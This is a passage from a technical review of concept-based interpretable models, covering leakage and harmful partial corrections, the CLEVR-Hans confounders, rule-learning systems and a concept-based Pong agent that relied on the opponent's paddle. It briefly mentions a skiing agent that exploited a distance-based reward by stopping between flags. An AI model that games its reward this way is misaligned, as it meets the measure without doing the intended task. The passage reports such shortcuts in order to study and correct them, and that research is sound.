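The paper also questions whether leaky models are harder to interpret. For each species, it compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid model and in the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks with different random starting weights. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.01. This shows that the hybrid model uses the named concepts in a similar way to the independent bottleneck, but not how much it relies on its 500 free units, since many small weights on those units could together outweigh five large ones.

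The robot experiments partly support the argument. In one, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept for foot shape, pointed or flat, with six particular kinds of foot. Four other kinds appeared only in the test, on 40% of the robots. Before any correction, the concept embedding model classified 85.8% of the robots correctly and the ordinary bottleneck 77.6%, so the leaked information was useful for classification. After full correction the difference was smaller, 87.6% against 85.7%, and neither model outperformed a network without concepts, which reached 88%.

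The vectors did contain the missing foot shape, but in a form that classifiers trained on familiar feet could not use reliably. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with new feet recovered the shape with 99% accuracy, while classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet got only 30% to 90% of the new ones right.

Another serious drawback of the free units is that they can hide a confounder from someone who wants to find and remove it. If an X-ray model detects a hospital tag through these units, the tag will not appear in any named score, and researchers cannot remove its influence by deleting a single weight. Similarly, a hybrid model could probably still use dogs to recognise tables after researchers deleted the weight of "dog". Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate, but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to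 answer them.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

Four months after this defence appeared, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, tested it under more realistic corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They asked what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, they define harm as the change in the average label loss $\mathcal{R}$:

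$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

A positive value means that the corrections made the predictions worse than no correction at all.

They first prove that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent harm. A version of their construction has one listed concept $C$ and one unlisted factor $U$, both 0 or 1, and the label is $Y = C + 3U$. The free unit is 0 if $U$ equals the predicted concept and 1 if it differs. The label predictor computes $U$ by comparing the free unit with the predicted concept.

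For an image with $C=1$ and $U=0$, the label is $Y=1$. Suppose the concept predictor wrongly outputs 0. This equals $U$, so the free unit is 0. The label predictor then computes $U$ as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 1. If a person corrects the concept to 1, the free unit stays at 0, so the label predictor computes $U$ as 1 and predicts 4, which is off by 3. The correction increases the error because the free unit gives the right value of $U$ only when combined with the concept predictor's original output.

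Localisation holds exactly in this construction, and the gap in sufficiency shrinks to zero as the concept predictor's error rate $p$ falls. The average squared error rises by $8p$ after correction. Verghese and colleagues show that the harm can be made arbitrarily large by replacing the factor 3 with ever larger numbers, but if the factor is fixed, the harm also shrinks to zero as $p$ falls. As already conceded in the defence, no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor matters too. Since there is only one concept, training with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$ would have penalised this label predictor.

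With several concepts, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$ tests only the state in which every concept is correct, so it can miss errors that occur when a user corrects only some of them. Suppose the model gives 0 for both "wing is black" and "beak is black" on a photo of a crow against a bright sky. The free units contain the bird's outline, and the label predictor has learned that this outline with two zeros means "crow". A user corrects the wing but not the beak. The label predictor now receives a black wing and a pale beak, which fit a rook, and the prediction changes from right to wrong. Correcting the beak as well would restore the right prediction.

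To measure how often this happens, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts for the bird photographs. For each set they trained three hybrid models and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. When the models were trained without any special loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. When they were trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}$, it lowered the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were still worse at some point than before the first correction.

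The third model had a further penalty on every step that increases the loss. If $\ell_S$ is the loss on an image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S,\, 0)\big]$$

Training samples such steps at random. The penalty can change the free units and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by making those scores less faithful. The penalty lowered the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed near 78% for all three models.

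The 91.2% counts any increase in the average loss, however small, so it makes the harm sound worse than it was. But an average can hide larger harm to particular images. The orders were random, whereas a doctor would probably start with the most suspicious concepts, which could make harm more or less common. Harm was greater when the listed concepts left more of the label unexplained, which is when leakage is supposed to be most useful.

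These results support the critics' claim that corrections to a leaky model can have unexpected effects, even after training designed to prevent them, but they do not support eliminating leakage. All three models were hybrids, so the experiment does not show whether corrections would have done less harm in a strict bottleneck with the same 50 concepts. The defence's figure of 47.6% suggests how much accuracy such a bottleneck could lose. Verghese and colleagues keep the free units and change the training instead. Their findings also limit the defence, because a model that improves once every concept is correct may still mislead a user who corrects only two or three.

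## Grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans: finding and correcting a confounder among objects

The scores of a concept bottleneck apply to the whole image, so they do not show which object has which attribute. Stammer and colleagues therefore built a classifier that represents a scene as a table with one row for each object, so that a person can correct the classifier by marking cells. They tested it on CLEVR-Hans, a data set they made for the purpose. The data set is named after both CLEVR, an earlier collection of computer-generated scenes, and the horse Clever Hans.

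### The scenes and their rules

A scene usually contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, is small or large, consists of rubber or metal, and has one of eight colours. The class of a scene depends on which objects it contains. CLEVR-Hans3, the simpler of two versions, has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Training and validation scenes | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
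| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has any colour |
| 2 | a small metal cube and a small sphere | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | no confounder | no change |

Each class has 3,000 training scenes, 750 validation scenes and 750 test scenes. The validation scenes contain the same confounders as the training scenes, but the test scenes do not.

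The rule for class 2 is easy to misread. The paper describes "a small sphere and small metal cube" and then adds that the sphere is metal in training. The supplement does not restate the rule. The sphere's material cannot be part of it, because the test scenes of class 2 include rubber spheres. According to the data set's web page, *CLEVR Hans*, the researchers kept one file of rules for the confounded scenes and another for the test scenes.

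Later papers differ on this point. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) gives the rule as a small metal cube and a small metal sphere, which is the confounded version. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) treats the sphere's material as irrelevant. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) reports that a program called NEUMANN learned a rule from the scenes that also doesn't depend on the sphere's material.

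A scene never satisfies the complete rules of two classes, but it may satisfy part of another class's rule. A class 2 scene can contain a large grey cube, for example, as long as it does not also contain a large cylinder.

CLEVR-Hans7 has these three classes and four more. One requires a small cyan object in front of two red objects, and in training the cyan object is always a cube. Another requires at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. The third requires three spheres in the left half of the image, and the fourth requires three metal cylinders in the right half. A tenth of the scenes in the sphere class also have the three cylinders. The paper counts four of the seven classes as confounded, but it describes only three with a link that changes between training and test.

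As with the coloured digits, a pixel mask cannot isolate the confounder, because the cube's grey colour and its shape occupy the same pixels. The same problem arises with the small sphere's metal surface.

### From the image to a table of objects

The system finds the objects with slot attention, a method that Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. A convolutional network turns the image into features $F$ at $P$ locations. The system also has ten slots $S$, vectors that start with random values and should each come to represent one object. It compares every location with every slot:

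$$B = \mathrm{softmax}_{\text{slots}}\!\left(\frac{k(F)\,q(S)^\top}{\sqrt{D'}}\right)$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a $D'$-dimensional space. The softmax runs over the slots, so the weights at each location add up to 1, and a higher weight for one slot leaves less for the others. If a location on the cube has a score of 2 with one of two slots and 0 with the other, the weights are $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12. The system updates each slot with the weighted average of the features at all locations, then repeats the comparison. After three rounds, each object should have its own slot. The weights $B$ also show where each slot's object lies in the image.

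Further layers turn each slot into a row of the table, with 15 columns for shape, size, material and colour, and three for the object's position. For shape, size and colour, Stammer and colleagues set the most likely value to 1 and the others to 0. This rounding removes the decimals that could carry hidden information about the label, as the wing scores of crows and ravens did. It also blocks gradients, so errors on the class label cannot reach the object module through these attributes.

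Stammer and colleagues pretrained the object module on the original CLEVR scenes, with the correct attributes of every object as labels. The module therefore learned what "grey" and "cube" mean from scenes without the CLEVR-Hans confounders.

A second module, the set transformer, predicts the class from the table. The order of the rows is arbitrary and doesn't affect the prediction. Each of two attention layers updates every row with a weighted mix of information from the other rows, so the module can respond to combinations, such as a large cube in one row and a large cylinder in another. A pooling layer then condenses the rows into one vector, and a linear layer turns this vector into class scores.

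### An explanation for each cell

To explain a prediction, Stammer and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the cells of the table instead of the pixels. The baseline is a table of zeros. If $\mathrm{IG}_j(z)$ is the attribution of cell $j$ in the table $z$, they keep only the positive values:

$$e_j = \max(\mathrm{IG}_j(z),\,0)$$

The printed formula has "min" where the text requires "max", so it would keep only the evidence against the class. It also adds up all the cells, although the later formulas need a separate score for each cell.

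A high score for "grey" in the large cube's row means that this object's colour supported the prediction. The system then selects each row $k$ with at least one score above a threshold $t$ and adds up the attention maps $B_k$ of the corresponding slots. The user sees which attributes mattered and where the objects are in the image. In the published examples, the uncorrected model's explanations include confounding attributes.

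With a zero baseline, a cell that contains 0 always gets a score of 0, which limits what the table can show. Suppose the model rejects a class 1 scene because the large cube is red. The cell for "grey" contains 0, so the explanation cannot show that the missing grey caused the error. The user can discover the shortcut only by looking at explanations of scenes with a grey cube.

The user must also know that grey isn't part of the rule. Every large cube in the class 1 training scenes is grey, so a person who knows only those scenes might accept "large grey cube" as a correct explanation.

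### Feedback as a mask over the table

The user gives feedback in a second table of zeros and ones, with a cell for each cell of the first. The system combines the masks for one scene, for a whole class and for all scenes with a logical "or":

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{scene}} \lor A^{\text{class}} \lor A^{\text{all}}$$

A mark in any of them therefore counts for scene $i$. Because the order of the rows varies, the user can state a condition, such as "if a scene belongs to class 1, then one object is a large cube", rather than refer to row numbers. The system then marks the cells that fit.

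Training then minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty for wrong explanations:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_i r(A^v_i, e^h_i) + (1-\lambda)\sum_i r(A^s_i, e^g_i)$$

In the first sum, $r$ compares a pixel mask $A^v$ with the explanation in the image, $e^h$. In the second, it compares the mask over the table, $A^s$, with the cell scores $e^g$. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two kinds of feedback. In the experiments, Stammer and colleagues gave pixel feedback only to an ordinary network and attribute feedback only to the object-level model.

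The form of $r$ depends on what the marks mean. If they show which cells the model should use, the penalty is the squared difference between the mask and the explanation, averaged over the $N$ training scenes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,d}\,(A_{id} - e_{id})^2$$

If the marks show which cells the model should not use, the penalty is the one Ross and colleagues introduced for pixel masks, applied to table cells instead of pixels. For each marked cell, it takes the derivative of the classes' summed log probabilities with respect to that cell and squares it.

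### The rule "never use grey" on two objects

Consider a scene with a large grey cube and a large red cylinder. Without the columns that play no part in the example, the table is:

| Object | Cube | Cylinder | Grey | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To keep the arithmetic short, let a weighted sum take the place of the set transformer, and let there be only two classes, "class 1" and "other". After training on scenes with grey cubes, the model might compute

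$$S = \text{cubes} + \text{cylinders} + 2\times\text{grey objects} - 2.5$$

and predict class 1 if $S$ is positive. This scene gets 1 + 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is correct. If the cube were blue, the score would be −0.5 and the prediction wrong. Applied to $S$, integrated gradients assign 1 to the cube cell, 1 to the cylinder cell and 2 to the grey cell in the first row. The explanation thus names grey as the most important attribute.

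The mask for "never use grey" is 1 in both cells of the grey column and 0 elsewhere. With $S = 1.5$, the model gives class 1 a probability of $p \approx 0.82$. The derivative in the penalty is $2(1-2p) \approx -1.27$ for each grey cell. Its square is about 1.61, so the two cells contribute about 3.23 before multiplication by the penalty strength. The cylinder's grey cell counts even though it contains 0, because the derivative measures what would happen if the cylinder became greyer. A penalty on integrated gradients would not count this cell.

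Training can reduce the penalty to zero by setting the weight for grey to 0. If the weights for cubes and cylinders rise to 2, the scene's score is still 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the colour of the cube makes no difference. The penalty also falls if the model merely becomes less certain, since $1-2p$ is 0 at $p = 0.5$, but the classification loss discourages that.

A weighted sum is too simple for the real rule because two large cubes would also get 1.5. The system needs the set transformer to check that both kinds of object are present.

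The wording of a global rule matters. Stammer and colleagues' motto, never to focus on colour, would be a harmful rule in CLEVR-Hans3 because class 3 depends on blue and yellow. In their experiment, they penalised only grey, which no class in the dataset requires.

### What the corrections achieved

The ordinary network was a shortened ResNet34, a common convolutional design. For the pixel feedback, Stammer and colleagues supplied the outlines of the relevant objects in every training scene and penalised the difference between these outlines and the network's explanation. For the attribute feedback, they supplied the true rule of each class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

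| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| Network with pixel feedback | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
| Object-level model | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| Object-level model with attribute feedback | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, pixel feedback improved the heatmaps but hardly changed the accuracy. The corrected maps clearly marked the relevant objects, yet the network still used the wrong property of one of them.

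The per-class results in the supplement by Stammer and colleagues show the shortcut. The network recognised only 12% of the class 1 test scenes and assigned 71% of them to class 2. It recognised 97% of class 2 and all of class 3. If the test colours are spread evenly over the eight possibilities, 12.5% of the large cubes are still grey, so a network that recognised class 1 only by a grey cube would score about 12% on that class. With pixel feedback, the network again recognised 12% of class 1. The confounder in class 2 had little effect, since the network recognised nearly all of these scenes even though some of the spheres were now rubber.

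The object-level model relied less on grey, but its reliance was still substantial. Before correction, it recognised 52.98% of the class 1 test scenes on average. Stammer and colleagues then trained it with the single rule against grey, which applied to scenes of every class, and its accuracy on class 1 rose to 83.50%.

Accuracy over all three classes, however, rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. The classes are equally large, so the overall figure is the average of the three class accuracies. This makes it possible to work out the average for classes 2 and 3:

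$$\frac{3\times 81.71 - 52.98}{2} \approx 96.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{3\times 83.26 - 83.50}{2} \approx 83.1$$

Classes 2 and 3 lost 13 points on average while class 1 gained about 30. The rule seems to have moved many of the errors from class 1 to the other two, though Stammer and colleagues describe the overall effect as a minor advantage. One possible cause is the second confounder, since the rule doesn't stop the model from requiring a metal sphere for class 2. The model may have relied on this more once it could no longer use grey. The penalty may also have made the model less certain in general. The results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 8.44 points for class 1 and 6.46 overall.

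Feedback with the complete rules did not have this drawback. In the supplement's per-class results, the model recognised 84% of class 1, 99% of class 2 and all of class 3. The difference suggests that it helped to tell the model which attributes to use as well as which one to avoid.

### Where the gains come from

The object-level model with attribute feedback scored 21 points higher than the ordinary network on CLEVR-Hans3. It was already 11.4 points ahead before any feedback, and the feedback added 9.6, so the 11.4 points are not evidence for interactive correction.

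Using a table does not fully explain it either, because the object module had learned from attribute labels for every object in the CLEVR scenes, whereas the ordinary network had only class labels. A fairer comparison would give the network the same labels, for example by training it to name the objects' attributes first. Such pretraining can make a large difference. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NEUMANN, which uses the same kind of object module, reached 97.43% on the test scenes with pretraining and 68.15% without it.

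The object module also accounts for most of the errors that remained after the feedback. When Stammer and colleagues replaced its output with the true attributes of each object, the corrected model's test accuracy was nearly perfect.

The outlines show which objects matter, and the attribute feedback also shows which of their properties matter. For class 1, the attribute feedback amounts to "large cube and large cylinder", which is the complete answer to the task. A user who can write that down has less need to train a classifier. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) supplied the class rules as a logic program and combined them with a pretrained slot attention module. Accuracy was above 98% on every part of CLEVR-Hans3 and above 92% on CLEVR-Hans7.

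The rule against grey is closer to what a real user might know, because it doesn't require the full definition of any class. But it raised overall accuracy by only 1.55 points, compared with 9.6 for the complete rules.

Pixel feedback raised the network's accuracy on CLEVR-Hans7 by 4.8 points, and attribute feedback raised the object-level model's by 4.0. The object-level model made fewer errors before feedback, but feedback removed 44% of them, compared with 31% of the network's. Most of the network's gain came from class 1, where accuracy rose from 43% to 73%. The claim that pixel feedback cannot correct a confounder in an object's colour is therefore too strong.

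A plausible explanation for this gain is that grey is a weaker clue than in CLEVR-Hans3, because seven classes provide more scenes in which a large grey cube appears without a large cylinder. Stammer and colleagues use this to explain why all the models did better on class 1 in the larger data set. The outlines may have helped further by drawing the network to the cylinder, whose colour is not confounded. If so, the feedback reduced the network's dependence on the grey cube without identifying grey as the problem. The network still misclassified 27% of the class 1 scenes, so it probably still relied on grey to some extent.

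Stammer and colleagues also measured how closely the cell scores matched the true rules by adding up the absolute differences between the two tables for each test scene. With attribute feedback, the average sum fell from 4.99 to 1.37 on CLEVR-Hans3 and from 7.26 to 3.35 on CLEVR-Hans7. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because training with this feedback penalises nearly the same difference, and a model could in principle produce the desired explanation and still depend on something else. The improvement was smallest, at 29%, for the two classes that require counting, such as the one with three spheres on the left. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the set transformer counts poorly.

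The researchers simulated the feedback from the true rules instead of collecting it from people, and it covered every training scene without mistakes. They did not test whether users would notice grey in the explanations or how many corrections they would need to make. The best penalty weight may also be hard to find, as with pixel masks, because the validation scenes contain the confounders too. The researchers used a weight of 1,000 for CLEVR-Hans3, 10 for CLEVR-Hans7 and 20 for the rule against grey.

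### Learning the rules instead of correcting them

The classes of CLEVR-Hans follow explicit rules, so a system can also search for a rule directly. Inductive logic programming does this by looking for a logical rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

NEUMANN is one such system. Slot attention first supplies it with statements about the objects, such as "object 1 is a cube", each with a probability. NEUMANN starts with general rules and makes them more specific by adding conditions. It gives each candidate rule a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the rules predict the labels. Usually one rule ends up with almost all the weight. The rule it found for class 1 requires a scene to contain a large cube and a large cylinder, but does not require either object to be grey.

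Accuracy averaged 96.67% on the validation scenes and 97.43% on the test scenes. An earlier program of the same kind, αILP, scored 97.5% and 97.52%. Neither received any feedback about the confounders. These figures are averages over three yes-or-no tasks, one for each class, whereas Stammer and colleagues' models chose among all three classes at once. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* lists both kinds of result in one table, although a yes-or-no task is easier to get right by guessing.

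The programs avoid the confounder because they add conditions only while these improve the result on the validation scenes. The true rule for class 1 has four conditions, two for each object, and already fits the confounded scenes. A fifth condition, "grey", would not improve the result, so the search stops before adding it.

This preference for short rules suits CLEVR-Hans3, where the confounder in each confounded class is an extra attribute of an object already in the rule. The true rule is therefore always shorter than the confounded one. With a different confounder, the confounded rule can easily be the shorter one. If every training scene of class 1 also contained a purple sphere, and no other scene did, the rule "there is a purple sphere" would have only two conditions. A program that prefers short rules would then choose this shortcut, though a user could still read the rule and reject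 it.

Even a readable rule can rest on coincidence when there are few examples. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* describes a version of the class 2 task with ten positive and ten negative scenes. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL found a rule that holds if a scene contains both a red object and a gold metal cylinder, or neither. The rule fits all but one of the images, although it does not involve the objects that define the class.

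A rough calculation shows why such rules are easy to find. An object description can specify or omit size, material, shape and colour, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 9 − 1 = 323 descriptions. These form about 52,000 pairs, and twice as many "exactly one" rules if either statement may be negated. If each rule matched each label independently with probability 1/2, its chance of fitting at least 19 of 20 scenes would be $21/2^{20}$, or about 1 in 50,000, so around two of the 104,000 rules would do so by accident. Real rules are not independent coin tosses, but the calculation indicates how little 20 scenes can rule out.

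### Rules without a prepared object module

A correct rule is useful only if the system recognises the objects, which usually takes many attribute labels. In *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024), NeSyGPT learns its rules from only 250 or 500 labelled scenes. But the researchers first train its vision-language model to list the objects' attributes, using 70,000 CLEVR scenes and then the 9,000 training scenes of CLEVR-Hans3.

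*Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) reduces this supervision to between 1% and 5%. With a rule learner added, accuracy on confounded and unconfounded scenes differed by 1.1 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 3.0 points on CLEVR-Hans7. The method trains the object module separately from the rules. According to the paper, if errors on the class label could change the object module, it might mix shape and colour to exploit the confounder. Another system, Neural Concept Binder, learns object concepts without attribute labels.

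ILP-CoT, a method by Peng and colleagues, requires no training. The researchers show five scenes at a time to a multimodal language model, Qwen-7B, which lists the objects' attributes and proposes a rule. The method keeps only the rule's form, for example "a scene belongs to the class if one object has property P and another has property Q". A logic program then searches for properties that fit the scenes. The researchers repeat this for 60 groups of scenes in each class and keep the most frequent rule. They then use the language model to determine which of the three rules applies to each test scene.

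ILP-CoT reached 81.85% accuracy on the test scenes, almost the same as the uncorrected object-level model, without any training on attribute labels. Accuracy was 35.85% when the language model had to produce the final rules itself, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and 51.60% when it predicted the classes directly. Depending on the number of facts in the task, the language model's lists of attributes left out facts in 41% to 55% of cases and included superfluous ones in 69% to 86%. The language model also made mistakes when applying a learned rule to new scenes, which the logic program could not prevent.

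de Olim Gaul and colleagues use stored cases in place of a single rule. In their method, a case can "attack" another case that has fewer features and a different class. Suppose the default prediction is class 1. A stored scene from another class contains a large cylinder and attacks the default. A class 1 scene with a large cylinder and a large cube attacks that scene in turn. For a new scene that contains both objects, the second attack cancels the first, so the prediction is class 1. For a scene with only the cylinder, the class 1 case is irrelevant and drops out, and the prediction is "other". The chain of attacks serves as the explanation.

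Some attributes matter for one object but not for another, so the method combines attributes into larger features. One feature can be "small metal cube" and another "small sphere", which leaves out the sphere's material. The method scored 75.59% on the validation scenes of CLEVR-Hans3 and 75.13% on the test scenes. The small difference suggests that it hardly used the confounders, but about a quarter of its answers were still wrong. A small drop from validation to test is therefore not enough to show that a system has learned the rules.

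### Baselines that differ between papers

De Olim Gaul and colleagues conclude that purely neural methods perform poorly on CLEVR-Hans. Their evidence includes a ResNet18 with a test accuracy of 48.71%, more than 20 percentage points below that of the network Stammer and colleagues trained. The next table compares the results on CLEVR-Hans3, in percent.

| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
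| ResNet34, shortened (Stammer and colleagues) | 99.55 | 70.34 |
| ResNet18 (de Olim Gaul and colleagues) | 59.02 | 48.71 |
| Object-level model (Stammer and colleagues) | 98.55 | 81.71 |
| Object-level model, rerun (de Olim Gaul and colleagues) | 98.86 | 82.43 |
| Slot attention with a simple classifier (de Olim Gaul and colleagues) | 55.00 | 52.97 |
| Object-level model with attribute feedback (Stammer and colleagues) | 100.00 | 91.31 |
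| Case-based argumentation (de Olim Gaul and colleagues) | 75.59 | 75.13 |
| ILP-CoT (Peng and colleagues) | 88.37 | 81.85 |
| NEUMANN, three yes-or-no tasks (*Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*) | 96.67 | 97.43 |

The ResNet18 reached only 59.02% on the validation scenes, where grey and metal still predict the class. It had not learned the training task well, with or without the shortcut, so its low test accuracy is weak evidence about confounders. Its accuracy fell by 10 points from validation to test, much less than the 29 points for Stammer and colleagues' network, which had learned the task by relying on grey. The object-level model gave nearly the same results in both papers, so its figures are safer to compare.

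Slot attention with a simple classifier also uses an object module, but its accuracy is low on both sets. Finding the objects is therefore not enough, and the part that combines them makes a large difference.

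## A Pong agent and photographs: object-level concepts beyond CLEVR-Hans

The object-level model for CLEVR-Hans worked on computer-generated scenes and needed attribute labels to train its object module. Researchers have since tried object-level concepts in a video game, where they found a confounder that nobody had planted. They have also tried them in rendered scenes without attribute labels and in photographs.

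### The paddle that follows the ball

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the opponent misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the points it wins or loses.

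Their agent chooses each action in three steps:

$$s_t \to \Omega_t \to \Gamma_t \to a_t$$

The Pong agent first turns the game state $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$ with their categories, positions, sizes and colours. It then applies a fixed set of functions to these objects to get relational concepts $\Gamma_t$, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. Finally, it selects the action $a_t$. For this step, Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network and then fitted a decision tree that imitates it, so a person can read each decision as a series of comparisons.

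The relations matter because a decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold and cannot easily subtract one position from another. Without the relations, the agents with decision trees did worse in six of the nine games tested, but those with neural networks did noticeably worse in only one.

In the published example from Pong, the tree's decision depended largely on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

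Suppose the ball is at height 80, the opponent's paddle at 79 and the agent's paddle at 60. The agent would move up under either the rule "move towards the ball's height" or the rule "move towards the opponent's height". To distinguish the two rules, Delfosse and colleagues used two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing, and in the other it stops moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, both concept-based agents and ordinary networks that receive the screen image did no better than random play if they had been trained on ordinary Pong.

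Heatmaps for the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. They marked the confounder, the opponent's paddle, but could not show that the agent used it as a substitute for the ball. The highlighting looks sensible, since a player who wants to hit the ball past the opponent needs to know where the opponent is.

An invisible opponent is also an unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the drop, as black patches did in the deletion tests on breast scans. The version with a motionless opponent is better in this respect because all three objects stay visible. Delfosse and colleagues count it as further evidence against the heatmaps, but they describe the size of the drop only for the invisible opponent.

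### Removing the opponent from the list

To correct the agent, the researchers deleted the opponent from its list of objects and trained it with the shorter list. The table shows the average score (points won minus points lost). For comparison, random play scores −20.7 and a human scores 14.6.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Network that receives the screen image | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
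| Concept-based agent with all objects | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
| Concept-based agent without the opponent | 17.5 | still plays successfully |

The corrected agent's inputs never include the opponent, so it plays just as well when the opponent is invisible. Its score in ordinary Pong is more informative, because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is. Delfosse and colleagues explain that it can play steep shots that are difficult for the opponent to catch. They removed colours and several relations along with the opponent, but the difference of 0.3 points between the two concept-based agents is much smaller than the variation between runs.

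The concepts also make it possible to correct the agent without removing the opponent from the list. The researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and report that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. Such rewards can have loopholes. In a skiing game, a reward based on the distance to the next two flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

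Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory, which makes recognition almost perfect. To imitate a real detector, they dropped 5% of the objects and shifted the positions by a few pixels. Agents with a neural action selector learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), combines an object module that learns without labels with readable rules for choosing the action.

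### Object concepts without attribute labels

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) also uses no attribute labels, though its scenes are still computer-generated. Like the CLEVR-Hans system, it assigns each object to a slot. Each slot consists of several blocks, each meant to represent one factor, such as colour. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the blocks, and the only training signal is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

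An algorithm then groups similar block values into clusters. Each cluster is a concept with a code such as "A3", the third cluster of block A. The system stores representative values $e_l$ of the clusters together with their codes $v_l$. For a new object with the block value $z$, it finds the nearest stored value and uses its code:

$$c = v_{l^*}, \qquad l^* = \arg\min_l\, d(e_l, z)$$

where $d$ is a distance. For example, if block C stores (0, 1) as C1 and (1, 0) as C2, an object with the value (0.9, 0.2) gets the code C2.

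The codes preserve most of the information about the objects. A classifier trained on 2,000 labelled objects recovered object attributes with 97.3% accuracy from at most 16 codes per object, compared with 98.9% from the original 2,048 numbers. With only 20 labelled objects, the codes gave higher accuracy, at 88.6% versus 79.1%.

The codes have no names, so a person has to find out what they mean. There are four ways to do this:

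- look at examples of a concept,
- compare the examples of two concepts,
- replace an object's block value with one from another concept and let the decoder draw the result,
- check which concepts have similar block values.

If two codes both mean purple, the person can merge them. The person can also delete a misplaced example or a whole concept, or add a new one.

The researchers tested such revisions on Sudoku puzzles in which objects replace the digits, for example a yellow sphere for every 1. One misclassified object can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures for each digit, the unrevised concepts solved about half of the puzzles, compared with about 61% for an object module trained on attribute labels. Simulated human revisions improved the results, especially with few examples. Revisions by the language model GPT-4 also improved the results with few examples but worsened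 them with many, because the model described the objects inconsistently and so removed or merged too much.

On the confounded version of CLEVR-Hans3, the explanation for class 1 consisted of five codes. From the examples, a person interpreted four as grey and one as large, and summarised the rule as "a large gray object". The explanation included neither a cube nor a cylinder, so a user who knew the true rule would have noticed the shortcut. The researchers tried two corrections. Penalising explanations that used grey clearly reduced the confounder's effect, and setting the grey concept to zero reduced it further.

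Deleting a learned concept is less precise than deleting a column from a labelled table. Grey was spread over four blocks, and one of its codes also encoded red, so setting that code to zero removes some information about red too. This does no harm in CLEVR-Hans3, where no class depends on red, but it could elsewhere.

### A network that helps and one that misleads

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, combined such concepts with a game between three networks. One network, Merlin, selects a few of an image's concepts to help the classifier, Arthur, find the correct class. Another, Morgana, selects the same number to lead Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur receives only the selected concepts, without any indication of which network selected them, and may also abstain.

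If $S$ is Merlin's selection, $\hat S$ is Morgana's and $y$ is the correct class, the two measures of success are

$$\text{completeness} = P[A(S) = y], \qquad \text{soundness} = P[A(\hat S) \in \{y, \text{refusal}\}]$$

Completeness is the accuracy with Merlin's help. Soundness is the share of images for which Morgana fails to produce a wrong answer. Arthur's training loss combines the errors from both selections:

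$$L_A = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}}$$

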